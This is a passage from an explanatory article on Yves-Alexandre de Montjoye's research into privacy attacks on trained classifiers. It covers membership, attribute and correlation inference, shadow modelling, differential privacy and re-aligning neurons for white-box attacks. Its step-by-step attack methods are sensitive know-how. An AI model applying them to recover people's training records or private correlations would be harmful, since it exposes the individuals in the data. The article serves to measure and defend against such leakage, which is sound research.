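# Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye's research on privacy attacks against trained machine learning models other than language models

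## How trained models reveal their training data

A machine learning model learns from examples, which are often records about people, such as hospital stays, purchases or photographs. The organisation that trains the model may release it but keep the records to itself. Even then, someone who can use the model, or who has a copy of it, can sometimes work out whether one person's record was among the examples, or what the examples had in common. Computer scientists call the methods for doing this privacy attacks, or inference attacks, and develop them largely to measure how much a model could leak after release.

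Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye studies privacy attacks on trained machine learning models at Imperial College London, where he is a professor and directs the AI Security and Privacy Lab. The lab was called the Computational Privacy Group until November 2025, according to its *News* page. He has a doctorate from MIT and did postdoctoral research at Harvard. According to the lab's *Team* page, he has also been a special adviser on AI and data protection to the EU justice commissioner Didier Reynders, and an expert appointed by Parliament to the Belgian data protection authority. Much of his earlier research concerned datasets rather than models. In 2019 he, Luc Rocher and Julien Hendrickx estimated that 15 demographic attributes are enough to correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The lab describes its approach as adversarial, meaning that its members attack systems to find their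 weaknesses.

### Classifiers and their confidence scores

The models in this research are classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. One classifier from the early literature uses a Texas hospital patient's record, including age, diagnosis and length of stay, to predict which of 100 procedures was the patient's main one. It outputs 100 probabilities, called confidence scores, that add up to 1. The procedure with the highest score is the prediction.

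Training leaves traces of the training data in a model's scores. A training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss on the training records. The usual loss for a single record is −log(p), where p is the score the model gives to the correct class. A score of 0.99 means a loss of about 0.01, and a score of 0.5 means a loss of about 0.69. Because the program lowers the loss on the training records, the finished model tends to give the correct class a higher score for those records than for similar records outside the training data. When the difference is large, the model has overfitted.

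Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, measured how far this difference exposes the training data. They used a commercial Google service to train classifiers on 10,000 shopping histories each, with between 2 and 100 classes of customer. They then tried to tell the training records (members) from other records (non-members). Precision, in the table below, is the share of the records the attack labelled as members that were in fact members. The test used equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing gives 50%.

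| Classes | Model's accuracy on training records | Model's accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

As the number of classes grows, the model overfits more and the attacker gets more scores per record. Shokri and colleagues think both increase leakage. Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because a model they trained with Amazon's service overfitted more than Google's 100-class model but leaked less. The Amazon model had 100% accuracy on training records and about 50% on new ones. The attack's median precision across classes was 84% on the Amazon model and 94% on the Google one.

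Hiding the scores helps only partly. When the researchers reduced another shopping model's output to just the class label, their attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%, still well above chance. The model made different mistakes on records in its training data than on other records, and the attack could use that difference.

### What attackers can see and what they look for

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs, like a customer who uses a model over the internet. White-box access adds the model's architecture (the layout of its layers) and its weights. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access, and anyone whose phone runs a model inside an app can get it with some effort. In *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*, Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023) cite a team that extracted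 245 models from 62,500 Android apps. They add that a developer cannot take back a released model, so people can try stronger attacks on it years later.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker tries to learn. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a particular disease, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker knows part of a record and tries to recover a missing value. In 2014, Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues tried to infer a patient's genotype from a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. A property inference attack targets a fact about the training data as a whole. Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues, who introduced this kind of attack under another name, could tell which dialect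 a speech recogniser had been trained on.

### Shadow modelling

Suppose a model gives a record a confidence score of 0.97. The record may have been in the training data, or it may simply be an easy one. The attacker cannot check, because the list of training records is secret. Shokri and colleagues got around this by training imitations of the target model, called shadow models, for which they did know the training records. Their method, which they presented at a security conference in 2017, has five steps:

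1. The attacker collects or generates data that resembles the target model's training data.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models, each on its own sample of this data, and keeps a second sample of the same size out of each model's training. Shokri and colleagues trained 20 shadow models for the shopping data and 100 for a set of small photographs.
3. The attacker runs both samples through each shadow model and collects the confidence scores. Scores for records that the shadow model trained on get the label "in", and the rest get the label "out".
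4. The attacker trains another classifier, the meta-classifier, to predict the label from the scores. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate one for each class of the target model, because the scores look different from class to class.
5. The attacker sends the record of interest to the target model and feeds the resulting scores to the meta-classifier, which outputs "in" or "out".

The method relies on models behaving similarly when they are trained on similar data with similar procedures. The patterns that the meta-classifier learns from the shadow models then also apply to the target model.

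A later version tests one record at a time. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained some shadow models with the record and others without it. They fitted one bell curve to the record's losses in the models trained with it and another to its losses in the models trained without it. The attacker then calculates the likelihood of the target model's loss under each curve and divides the first likelihood by the second. A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data. This corrects for easy records, which have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes this likelihood ratio attack as the state of the art when the attacker can train enough shadow models.

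Besides membership, an attacker can use shadow models to infer properties of the training dataset as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it. In this property inference attack, the attacker trains half of the shadow models on data with few women and half on data with many, then trains a meta-classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart.

What the attacker must know beforehand in the 2017 attack includes the format of the model's inputs and outputs, and the full record under investigation with its correct class. The attacker must also know the model's type and training algorithm, or have access to the same commercial service that produced it. The shadow models also need data, and Shokri and colleagues tried several sources for it on the 100-class Google model. Precision was 93.5% with real shopping records from the same population. It fell to 79.5% when they knew only how common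 each product was and drew each purchase independently.

They also tried starting with no data. They repeatedly changed a random record and kept the changes that raised the target model's confidence in a chosen class. Each record took 156 queries on average. The attack's precision was 89.6%, but it found only about half of the members and did very badly on classes with few training records. They also doubted that the search would work for high-resolution images, because there are far too many possible inputs to explore.

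### Measuring the success of an attack

Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker labels a record a member of the training data if its score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold identifies more members but also mislabels more non-members. The true positive rate is the share of members the attack identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it labels as members.

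The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises the attack's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three members get the numbers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three non-members get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The member has the higher number in eight of the nine possible member and non-member pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

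The attack's results also depend on the threshold. For the same six records, a threshold of 0.75 correctly identifies two of the three members and mislabels no non-members, which is a true positive rate of 67% at a false positive rate of 0%. To identify the third member, the attacker has to lower the threshold below 0.4, which also mislabels one of the three non-members as a member. Researchers with thousands of records usually fix the false positive rate at around 1% (ten errors per 1,000 non-members) or 0.1% and report the true positive rate at that level.

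Carlini and colleagues argue that the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is the right measure, because average accuracy can hide serious harm. They compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a threat to anybody. They also found that a simple attack, which calls a record a member when its loss is low, had an accuracy of 60% on an image classifier but caught no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack was good at recognising non-members, which is of little use to someone trying to expose a person in the data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as the usual way to assess attacks.

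### Differential privacy

All of these measures depend on the attack, and a better attack may come along. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit that holds for every attack. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it for a randomised procedure K that takes a dataset and produces a result. For a machine learning model, K is the training procedure and the result is the trained model. K is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and every set S of possible results,

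Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 for ε = 1. For ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit.

The definition limits membership inference. If S is the set of models that would lead an attacker to say "this person was in the data", the formula means that the true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, no attack can have a true positive rate above 2.7%, however much the attacker knows from other sources. Developers achieve differential privacy by adding randomness, which makes models less accurate, and a smaller ε generally requires more randomness. According to NIST, the US standards institute, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used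 the technique, but a lack of standards can make it harder to adopt and use well.

The guarantee covers what a person risks by being in the dataset, but not what others can learn about that person from facts about the population. Dwork's example is Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part, so the harm comes from the finding, not her participation. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) treat this limit as deliberate, since the purpose of such studies is to learn about populations.

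Shokri and colleagues made the same distinction. They reasoned that a model that works on new people must reflect correlations that hold for everyone, and that its developer cannot hide those correlations.

### What earlier attacks had left open

De Montjoye and his co-authors were less willing to disregard what a model reveals about its training data as a whole. *Correlation inference attacks against machine learning models* (Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye, 2024; preprint 2021) gives the example of a model that scores patients for depression. Such a model might reveal that the inner-city patients in its training data were more likely to have used illegal drugs, and someone could use that to target them. The model does not need to reveal this to score patients, and differential privacy is not meant to prevent it.

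Existing attacks were poorly suited to testing whether models leak correlations in their training data. Most targeted single records, and they usually relied on the attacker having part of the training data or a sample from the same population. An attacker with such a sample could estimate the correlations directly from it and would hardly need the model. Creţu and colleagues also doubted that real attackers often have such data. They therefore designed a correlation attack that trains its shadow models only on synthetic records.

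The other open problem was why access to a model's weights did not reliably help attackers. In their study of white-box attacks, Cretu and colleagues report that the straightforward extension of shadow modelling to a network's internal values did worse than the black-box version. Combining the internal values with the confidence scores did not reliably help either. Yet a white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has and more, so the attack should work at least as well. If these results reflected the true risk, publishing a model's weights would add little risk beyond letting people query it. Cretu and colleagues suspected instead that the attacks were flawed, because shadow models may learn much the same features as the target but hold them in different positions.

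## Inferring correlations between input variables, 2021 to 2024

A classifier that predicts an output Y from several inputs needs to estimate how likely each class is given the inputs, but not how the inputs relate to each other. Creţu and colleagues tested whether it still reveals correlations between the inputs. In the depression example, Y is the patient's depression status, and the attacker wants to know how strongly two of the inputs, living in the inner city and using illegal drugs, are correlated.

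The researchers measured the relationship between two variables with the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the variables lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The attacker tries to infer which of three equal ranges the correlation falls in, rather than its exact value: negative (below −1/3), low (from −1/3 to 1/3) or positive (1/3 and above). A random guess is right 33.3% of the time.

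### What the attacker knows

The attacker has no real records, not even from a similar population. They do know how each variable is distributed on its own, such as the spread of ages, which organisations often publish. They also have black-box access to the model and know its type and training settings. Finally, they know some of the correlations in the training data, which the researchers call correlation constraints. There are three scenarios:

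- **S1:** The attacker knows how each of the two inputs under attack correlates with the output.
- **S2:** The attacker knows how every input correlates with the output. This is the default.
- **S3:** The attacker knows every correlation except the one under attack.

With only two inputs and one output, the three scenarios are identical.

Creţu and colleagues chose S2 as the default because a developer is unlikely to keep the relationship between inputs and output secret when the model exists to predict the output from the inputs. An attacker can also estimate these correlations by querying the model. On logistic regression models trained on data about football players, random guesses had an average error of 0.584, while estimates from 100 queries had an average error of 0.214, which is still about a third of the width of one of the three ranges.

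### Guessing without the model

Some of the answer follows from the correlation constraints alone, because two inputs that both correlate strongly with the same output must also correlate with each other. Let a be the correlation between X1 and Y, and b the correlation between X2 and Y. The correlation between X1 and X2 then has to lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

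This is because, if variables are pictured as arrows, the correlation between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. When X1 and X2 both point in nearly the same direction as Y, the angle between X1 and X2 cannot be large.

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.7, the correlation between the inputs must be between about 0.13 and 0.99. Most of this interval is in the "positive" range, so the attacker guesses "positive". If every value in the interval is equally likely, this guess is right about 76% of the time. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, the interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98, and the guess "positive" is certain to be right. If both a and b are 0, the interval runs from −1 to 1 and the attacker learns nothing.

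The researchers call this the model-less attack. It is needed as a baseline because comparing an attack on the model with random guessing would attribute to the model information that the attacker already had. Across all possible combinations of a and b, it was right 56.0% of the time. It can also be a real attack, for example when a research team publishes the correlations but not the model.

### Attacking the model

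The model-based attack uses shadow models, like the membership attacks of Shokri and colleagues, but trains them entirely on synthetic data:

1. The attacker generates thousands of correlation matrices, which are tables of the correlations between every pair of variables. Each must agree with the known correlations and be mathematically possible. The attacker fills in one entry at a time, works out what range the earlier entries leave open, and draws a value from that range at random. In S1 and S2 the correlation under attack comes first after the constraints, so that every value in its range is equally likely.
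2. For each matrix, the attacker generates a dataset with a Gaussian copula. This method draws records from a multi-dimensional bell curve with the chosen correlations, then converts each variable to its known distribution by matching percentiles. A value at the 90th percentile of the bell curve for age, for example, becomes the 90th percentile of the real ages. The conversion can change the correlations, so the attacker adjusts the constraints beforehand to compensate.
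3. The attacker trains a shadow model on each dataset, using the target model's training algorithm and settings. In the preprint, Creţu and colleagues trained 5,000 shadow models for datasets of three to five variables and 10,000 for six to ten.
4. The attacker sends the same 100 synthetic records to every shadow model and trains a meta-classifier to predict the range of the correlation from the 100 confidence scores. The attacker then applies it to the target model's scores for those records.

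Earlier property inference attacks mostly distinguished between a few very different possibilities, such as whether 23% or 37% of the faces in a dataset were older people. This attack has to cover every value the correlation could take, so it needs many shadow models.

### Results on synthetic data

Creţu and colleagues attacked logistic regression models and small neural networks. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. The neural networks had two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 neurons. When the models had two inputs and one output, the attack was right 95.6% of the time against logistic regression and 82.3% of the time against the neural networks.

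Logistic regression leaks so much because its weights depend on how strongly the inputs are correlated. This is easiest to see in linear regression, a simpler related model. If all variables are on the same scale and r is the correlation between the two inputs, the weight of X1 is (a − br)/(1 − r²), and the weight of X2 is the same with a and b swapped. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.7 again, the weights are about 0.69 and 0.56 if r is 0.2. If r is 0.9, they are about 0.89 and −0.11, because X2 then adds very little information beyond X1. An attacker who knows a and b can therefore infer r from the model's behaviour.

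Some of the leakage may therefore come from the model predicting well rather than from a fault in training. Creţu and colleagues leave open whether a model could learn its task without this leakage.

When neither input correlates with the output, both weights are near zero and give the attacker little information. The attack's accuracy against logistic regression fell to 47.2%, which is still better than chance, even though the model's own predictions are no better than random. The researchers attribute this to the model being fitted to a finite set of records, so the distribution of the inputs affects the trained model even when the inputs are useless for prediction.

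The neural network leaked less than the logistic regression, even though it had 292 weights and the regression had only 3. The researchers think this is because training a network can end in many different solutions, depending on its random starting weights, so the shadow models imitate the target less closely. Access to the network's weights improved the attack only when the attacker also knew the random seed used to generate the starting weights.

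The attack becomes less accurate as the number of variables grows. In S2, its accuracy against logistic regression was 96.1% with three variables, 70.4% with six and 58.2% with ten, while the model-less attack stayed at around 49%. With ten variables, there are 36 unknown correlations between inputs, compared with one when there are three variables, and any two inputs are less likely to matter much to the prediction. The attack is more accurate for inputs that do matter. With six variables, it was right 90.6% of the time when at least one of the two inputs had an absolute correlation of 0.8 or more with the output, and 62.7% when neither exceeded 0.2.

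The attacker did not lose much accuracy by knowing less. In S1, accuracy was 63.4% with six variables and 55.5% with ten. In S3, it rose to 99.9% with ten variables, but little of this can be attributed to the model, because the attacker already knows 44 of the 45 correlations and having the model helped only with up to eight variables.

### Results on real data

The researchers also used three real datasets. Fifa19 describes football players, and the models predicted whether a player's market value was above the median. Communities and Crime describes places in the United States, and the models predicted whether any murders had occurred in a place. Musk describes molecules, and the models classified them as musks or non-musks. Each model used only three input variables, drawn at random from the dataset. The table gives the attack's accuracy with the usual three ranges and with five narrower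 ones.

| Ranges | Dataset | Random guess | Without the model | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fifa19 | 33.3% | 60.2% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| 3 | Communities and Crime | 33.3% | 73.6% | 86.0% | 75.6% |
| 3 | Musk | 33.3% | 67.8% | 82.0% | 56.3% |
| 5 | Fifa19 | 20.0% | 29.4% | 79.1% | 61.2% |
| 5 | Communities and Crime | 20.0% | 27.6% | 70.6% | 56.0% |
| 5 | Musk | 20.0% | 28.7% | 72.0% | 41.7% |

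With three correlation ranges, the attack did worse on Musk neural networks than the model-less attack, which guesses without using the model, and beat it by only two percentage points on Communities and Crime networks. Creţu and colleagues call the model-less attack's accuracy artificially high because most correlations in the real datasets are close to zero and that attack usually guesses "low".

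With five ranges, the model-based attack beats the model-less baseline in every case, but the baseline is also weaker. According to the preprint, when the possible values cover several ranges completely, the model-less attack picks one of them at random. An attacker who always guessed the middle range would probably do better than 29%, because real correlations cluster there. The lower half of the table therefore probably overstates how much access to the models improves the attack. The logistic regression results hold despite this, at least on Fifa19, where the attack gained 31 points even with three ranges.

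The models in these experiments were much simpler than most models in use. They had at most ten variables, and the networks had a few hundred weights. The ranges were also wide. The full Fifa19 dataset has 53 usable inputs, and the decline from three variables to ten gives little reason to expect the attack to work well on a model that uses all of them. The attacker also needs to know each variable's distribution, though not precisely. When the researchers gave the attacker only a five-bar histogram of each variable, accuracy on Fifa19 fell from 91.2% to 82.9%.

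### Defences

The attack on logistic regression still worked when the number of queries was limited, a restriction that a company offering a model over the internet can place on each customer. With three variables, one query gave 79.1% accuracy, and five queries brought it close to its maximum. With five variables, one query gave 59.0%, and the attack needed about 100 to get close to its maximum.

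Hiding the confidence scores also did little to stop the attack. When the model output only the class label, the attack's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 90.8% with three variables and from 78.4% to 71.9% with five.

Creţu and colleagues then trained logistic regression models with differential privacy. When ε was large, the models were accurate and the attack worked. The models were useless by the time ε was small enough that the attack did no better than guessing without the model. This is to be expected, because removing one record from a dataset of 1,000 hardly changes its correlations, so a model can reveal them and still be differentially private. The noise hides the correlations between inputs only when there is enough of it to also hide the relationship between inputs and output.

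*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for training models jointly on private data, reaches a similar conclusion about attribute inference, although a strict guarantee (ε below 1) may reduce the risk somewhat.

The correlation attack doesn't require any influence over training, but other work shows that attackers can learn more about a dataset if they can add records to it. In *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021), the attacker chooses a property, adds specially designed records to the training data, and queries the trained model for class labels to find out how common the property is. The attack was more than 90% accurate when the attacker supplied 9% to 10% of the training data.

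Researchers have also developed defences specifically against property inference. According to *QuanText* (2026), which studies the same problem for shared text, most of these defences are for classifiers and use techniques such as adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model to withstand a simulated attacker.

### From correlations to facts about a person

Correlations can also help an attacker who is after one person's data. *Using generative models to design more realistic privacy adversaries* (2024), a doctoral thesis that de Montjoye supervised, presents them as a way to carry out attribute inference with less outside data. The attacker knows everything in a person's record except one sensitive value, and proceeds in three steps:

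1. The attacker uses the correlation attack on every pair of inputs.
2. The attacker generates many synthetic datasets and keeps those whose correlations fall in the inferred ranges.
3. The attacker looks in these datasets for records that resemble the known part of the person's record, and takes the average of their sensitive values as the guess.

Creţu and colleagues tested this attack on logistic regression models trained on 1,000 different selections of four variables from the Fifa19 dataset, with 500 target records for each. They split the sensitive value into three equally common levels. The attack inferred the correct level 49.7% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

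The best earlier methods, including one from *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022), were right 46.5% of the time. In that method, the attacker tries each possible sensitive value in the record and checks which one leads the model to predict the person's known class, using the model's confidence to settle ties. An attacker without the model, using only the correlation between the sensitive variable and the output, was right 41.7% of the time. With the new method, access to the model added eight percentage points to that figure, about three more than with the best earlier methods. These gains are modest, and half of the new method's guesses were still wrong.

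### The imputation objection

Statisticians have long used imputation to fill in missing survey answers from the answers of similar people. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) asked whether attribute inference attacks do anything more. If the attacks only impute, a correct guess about a person is not evidence that the model leaked that person's record.

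Jayaraman and Evans trained neural networks on 50,000 hospital or census records and compared the black-box attacks that existed at the time with an imputation method that did not use the model. When both had plenty of data from the same population, the attacks revealed almost nothing that imputation did not. In three of four tests, the attack by Mehnaz and colleagues did worse than always guessing the most common value. The risk was also the same for people inside and outside the training data.

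When the attacker had little data, however, attacks on the model outperformed imputation because the model provided information about the population. In one test, the attacker had to pick the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic, from a population in which about 28% were. With 5,000 records to learn from, imputation was right about 62% of the time and the best black-box attack 60%. With only 50 records, imputation was right 24% of the time, the black-box attack 33%, and an attack that used the network's internal values 50%.

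Creţu and colleagues reply that their attacker has no sample of the population and has to extract the statistics from the model. In that setting, their attack did better than Jayaraman and Evans's black-box methods, which scored 46.5% and 41.7%. They also replaced the last step of their attack with Jayaraman and Evans's prediction rule and found no improvement.

The reply shows that the attacker gains from having the model, but the attack is still imputation by design, with a synthetic population in place of a real one. No step depends on whether the person's record was in the training data, so the attack should work about as well on similar people whose records were not in it. The article's main text does not report a comparison of the two groups. The 49.7% is best read as measuring what the model reveals about a population and how much that helps someone guess about its members.

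### Whether leaking population statistics harms privacy

Jayaraman and Evans note that many researchers regard inferences about a population, like the finding that raised the premiums of Dwork's smoker, as science, not a privacy risk. They agree only if the attacker already knows the population's statistics. They also cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who would count it as a privacy risk whenever a model's population statistics allow more accurate guesses about an individual, even one whose record was not in the training data.

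The depression example also differs from the smoking study, whose researchers meant to publish the link with cancer and could weigh the benefits against the harm. A clinic that releases a model for scoring depression reveals how drug use varies between neighbourhoods without having decided to, and perhaps without knowing it.

Creţu and colleagues also give the example of a model that controls motorway signals and was trained on data from local vehicles. If an insurer learned from the model that darker cars in the area have more accidents, it could charge their owners more. As with the smoker, staying out of the data would not protect them. Both examples are hypothetical, and the researchers report no case of someone using such an attack to cause harm. The European Data Protection Board cited their paper in a 2024 opinion.

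The same attack could be useful to an auditor. Suppose a developer says its training data is representative and publishes figures for age and income that look balanced. The data could still be unrepresentative if nearly all the older people in it are rich. The separate figures would not show this, but an auditor could find it without access to the records by extracting the correlation between age and income from the model.

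## Attacking models through their weights, 2023 to 2024

Access to a model's weights had not reliably helped attackers, although it should have. In the correlation study by Creţu and colleagues, it helped against neural networks only when the attacker also knew the target model's random seed and could start every shadow model from the same initial weights as the target.

The white-box attack with the seed inferred the correct range 94.5% of the time with three variables, 88.4% with six and 78.3% with ten. The last figure is about 30 percentage points better than guessing without the model. The black-box attack gained at most 4.6 points from the seed. With four or more variables, the networks now leaked more than logistic regression.

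So the weights held a lot of information about the correlations, but the meta-classifier could not extract it when the shadow models had started from different initial weights.

### Why the order of neurons matters

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Take a network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons:

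h1 = ReLU(2x), h2 = ReLU(−x), output = 3·h1 + 5·h2.

For x = 1, the activations are (2, 0) and the output is 6. Now swap the two neurons, along with their output weights:

h1 = ReLU(−x), h2 = ReLU(2x), output = 5·h1 + 3·h2.

The output for x = 1 is still 6, and the two networks agree for every other x, but the activations are now (0, 2). Suppose the target model is the first network and the shadow models all resemble the second. If the neuron that computes ReLU(2x) reveals membership, the meta-classifier learns to read the second neuron. The ReLU(2x) neuron is first in the target model, so the meta-classifier reads the wrong one.

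This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 500 neurons has 500! possible orders, a number with 1,135 digits, and the network computes the same function in all of them. Cretu and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean that a shadow model's features are in different positions from the target's. The output layer avoids this problem because training ties each output neuron to one class, which is why shadow models work well for black-box attacks.

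### What causes misalignment

Karan Ganju and colleagues found in 2018 that misalignment weakens property inference attacks. Cretu, Daniel Jones, de Montjoye and Shruti Tople were the first to study the causes of misalignment systematically. Their paper appeared in the *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* in 2024, and the publication record lists its code and data as reproduced.

The researchers used CIFAR10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Their network had two convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns with 20 and 50 filters, followed by layers of 500 and 10 ordinary neurons. A shadow model can differ from the target in its training data, its starting weights, the order of its training records, and its dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training to reduce overfitting). They changed these factors one at a time and then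 together.

After training, they measured the Euclidean distance between the two models' weights, layer by layer and position by position. For comparison, they shuffled the target model's own neurons and measured how far its weights moved.

| Difference from the target model | Distance in first layer | Distance in third layer |
|---|---|---|
| Target model with its own neurons shuffled | 11.81 | 31.87 |
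| Starting weights only | 12.09 | 30.46 |
| Order of training records only | 3.42 | 21.51 |
| Dropout only | 3.52 | 21.25 |
| Training data only (no records in common) | 5.11 | 24.24 |
| Everything except starting weights | 5.17 | 24.92 |
| Everything | 12.44 | 30.98 |

Different starting weights alone put a shadow model about as far from the target as a random shuffle does, while completely different training photographs have a much smaller effect. A likely reason is that each neuron develops from whatever pattern its starting weights happen to favour slightly.

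The contrast is weaker in large layers. In the 512-neuron first layer of a network for shopping records, changing only the order of the records gave a distance of 47.6, compared with 56.3 for different starting weights and 57.2 for a shuffle.

Unrepresentative data may not make an attacker's shadow models any more misaligned with the target model. In a small experiment on photographs of celebrities, the target model learned to recognise smiles by training only on older faces. Shadow models trained on mostly young faces were no more misaligned with it than one trained on older faces.

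The finding also explains why an attack by Borja Balle and colleagues for reconstructing training records failed unless the shadow models started from the target model's initial weights.

### Re-aligning shadow models

Attackers rarely know the starting weights, but they can reorder a shadow model's neurons after training. Cretu and colleagues adapted methods for this from research on merging neural networks. For each layer of a shadow model, the attacker does the following:

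1. Score how similar each neuron is to each neuron in the same layer of the target model. The score can compare the neurons' weights, or their activations on the same 500 records.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.
3. Move the shadow model's neurons into the matching positions.
4. Reorder the connecting weights in the neighbouring layer in the same way, so that the shadow model still computes the same function. Then go on to that layer.

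For example, suppose the target's two hidden neurons have input weights 2 and −1, and the shadow model's have −0.9 and 2.1. In their current order, the weights differ by 2.9 and 3.1, or 6.0 in total. Swapping the shadow model's neurons reduces the differences to 0.1 each, or 0.2 in total, so the algorithm swaps them.

A method that compares weights has to start from something that is in the same order in every model. Bottom-up matching starts from the input pixels and compares the weights coming into each neuron, beginning with the first layer. Top-down matching starts from the output classes and compares the weights going out. Errors build up from layer to layer, so each method works best near its starting point. In the first layer, bottom-up matching reduced the distance from 12.44 to 8.87, and top-down matching to only 10.80. In the last layer, top-down matching reduced it from 12.87 to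 5.71, and bottom-up matching to only 11.01.

Neither method changed the distance much in the large third layer. An older method by Ganju and colleagues, which sorts neurons by the sum of their input weights, hardly helped in any layer.

### What re-alignment adds to an attack

The researchers then ran membership inference attacks on the same kind of network, using ten shadow models per attack. The target models were badly overfitted, with 99.9% accuracy on training photographs and 67.5% on new ones.

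They first used only the activations of the second-to-last layer. An auditor who already knows some of the members can train the meta-classifier on the target model itself, which avoids misalignment. This attack had an AUC of 0.805. With ordinary shadow models the AUC was 0.509, close to random guessing, and with top-down re-alignment it was 0.813. Attackers who knew the starting weights got 0.750 without re-alignment.

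A stronger attack adds two other kinds of information. The first is the gradients, which measure how much the loss on a record would change if each weight changed slightly. Misalignment affects them less, probably because their overall size differs between members and non-members and does not depend on the order of the neurons.

The second is input activations, the researchers' term for the separate contributions that add up to the score for the correct class. In the two-neuron example, a black-box attacker sees only the total of 6, while a white-box attacker sees that 6 came from the first neuron and 0 from the second. For an auditor attacking the small CIFAR10 network, adding input activations to the outputs and gradients raised the AUC from 0.839 to 0.860.

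The table shows the AUC of attacks that combine all this information from the last layer. The final column gives the result for the best re-alignment method tried.

| Data and network | Black-box | White-box, misaligned | White-box, re-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small network | 0.815 | 0.837 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | 0.630 | 0.678 | 0.684 |
| Texas hospital records | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.878 |
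| Shopping records (Purchase100) | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.750 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.585 | 0.689 | 0.691 |

Re-alignment clearly helped only on the small CIFAR10 network. The gain on hospital records was within the margin of error, and the other gains were tiny. Misalignment therefore explains why attacks on activations alone failed, but it matters much less once the attacker also uses gradients. The white-box attack had its largest advantage on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, where re-alignment added almost nothing.

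Cretu and colleagues recommend re-alignment as a routine step because it takes little extra work and, they report, never made an attack worse. A few averages fell slightly, such as from 0.678 to 0.672 with one method on VGG16, but by less than the margin of error.

The difference is easier to see at a low false positive rate. On the small CIFAR10 network, with 1% of non-members wrongly identified as members, the re-aligned attack identified 12.3% of members, the misaligned attack 7.8% and the black-box attack 7.2%. The differences were smaller on hospital and shopping records.

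These comparisons may understate what black-box attackers can do. The likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues needs hundreds of shadow models to perform best, and with only ten it did no better than the older black-box attack. Cretu and colleagues could not feasibly train hundreds. They expect white-box attacks tailored to each record to improve with more models too.

### Defences

Reducing overfitting removed most of the risk. The researchers retrained VGG16 with stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, and stopped training once accuracy on the training photographs was five points higher than on others. The AUC fell to 0.531 for the black-box attack and 0.535 for the white-box attack. The model's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.4%.

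Differential privacy reduced accuracy more. With ε = 50, the small CIFAR10 network was only 49% accurate, and both kinds of attack had an AUC of 0.506. A network for shopping records was 69.2% accurate at the same ε, and the attacks again did hardly better than guessing. The formal guarantee at ε = 50 is meaningless, so the evidence of protection is only empirical. For all these defences, the researchers reported only the attacks' AUC, which could be low even if a few records were exposed.

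### Whether weights can add anything in principle

Some researchers had argued that no attack could gain from the weights. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived the best possible membership attack on the assumption that training produces weights θ with a probability proportional to

exp(−L(θ)/T),

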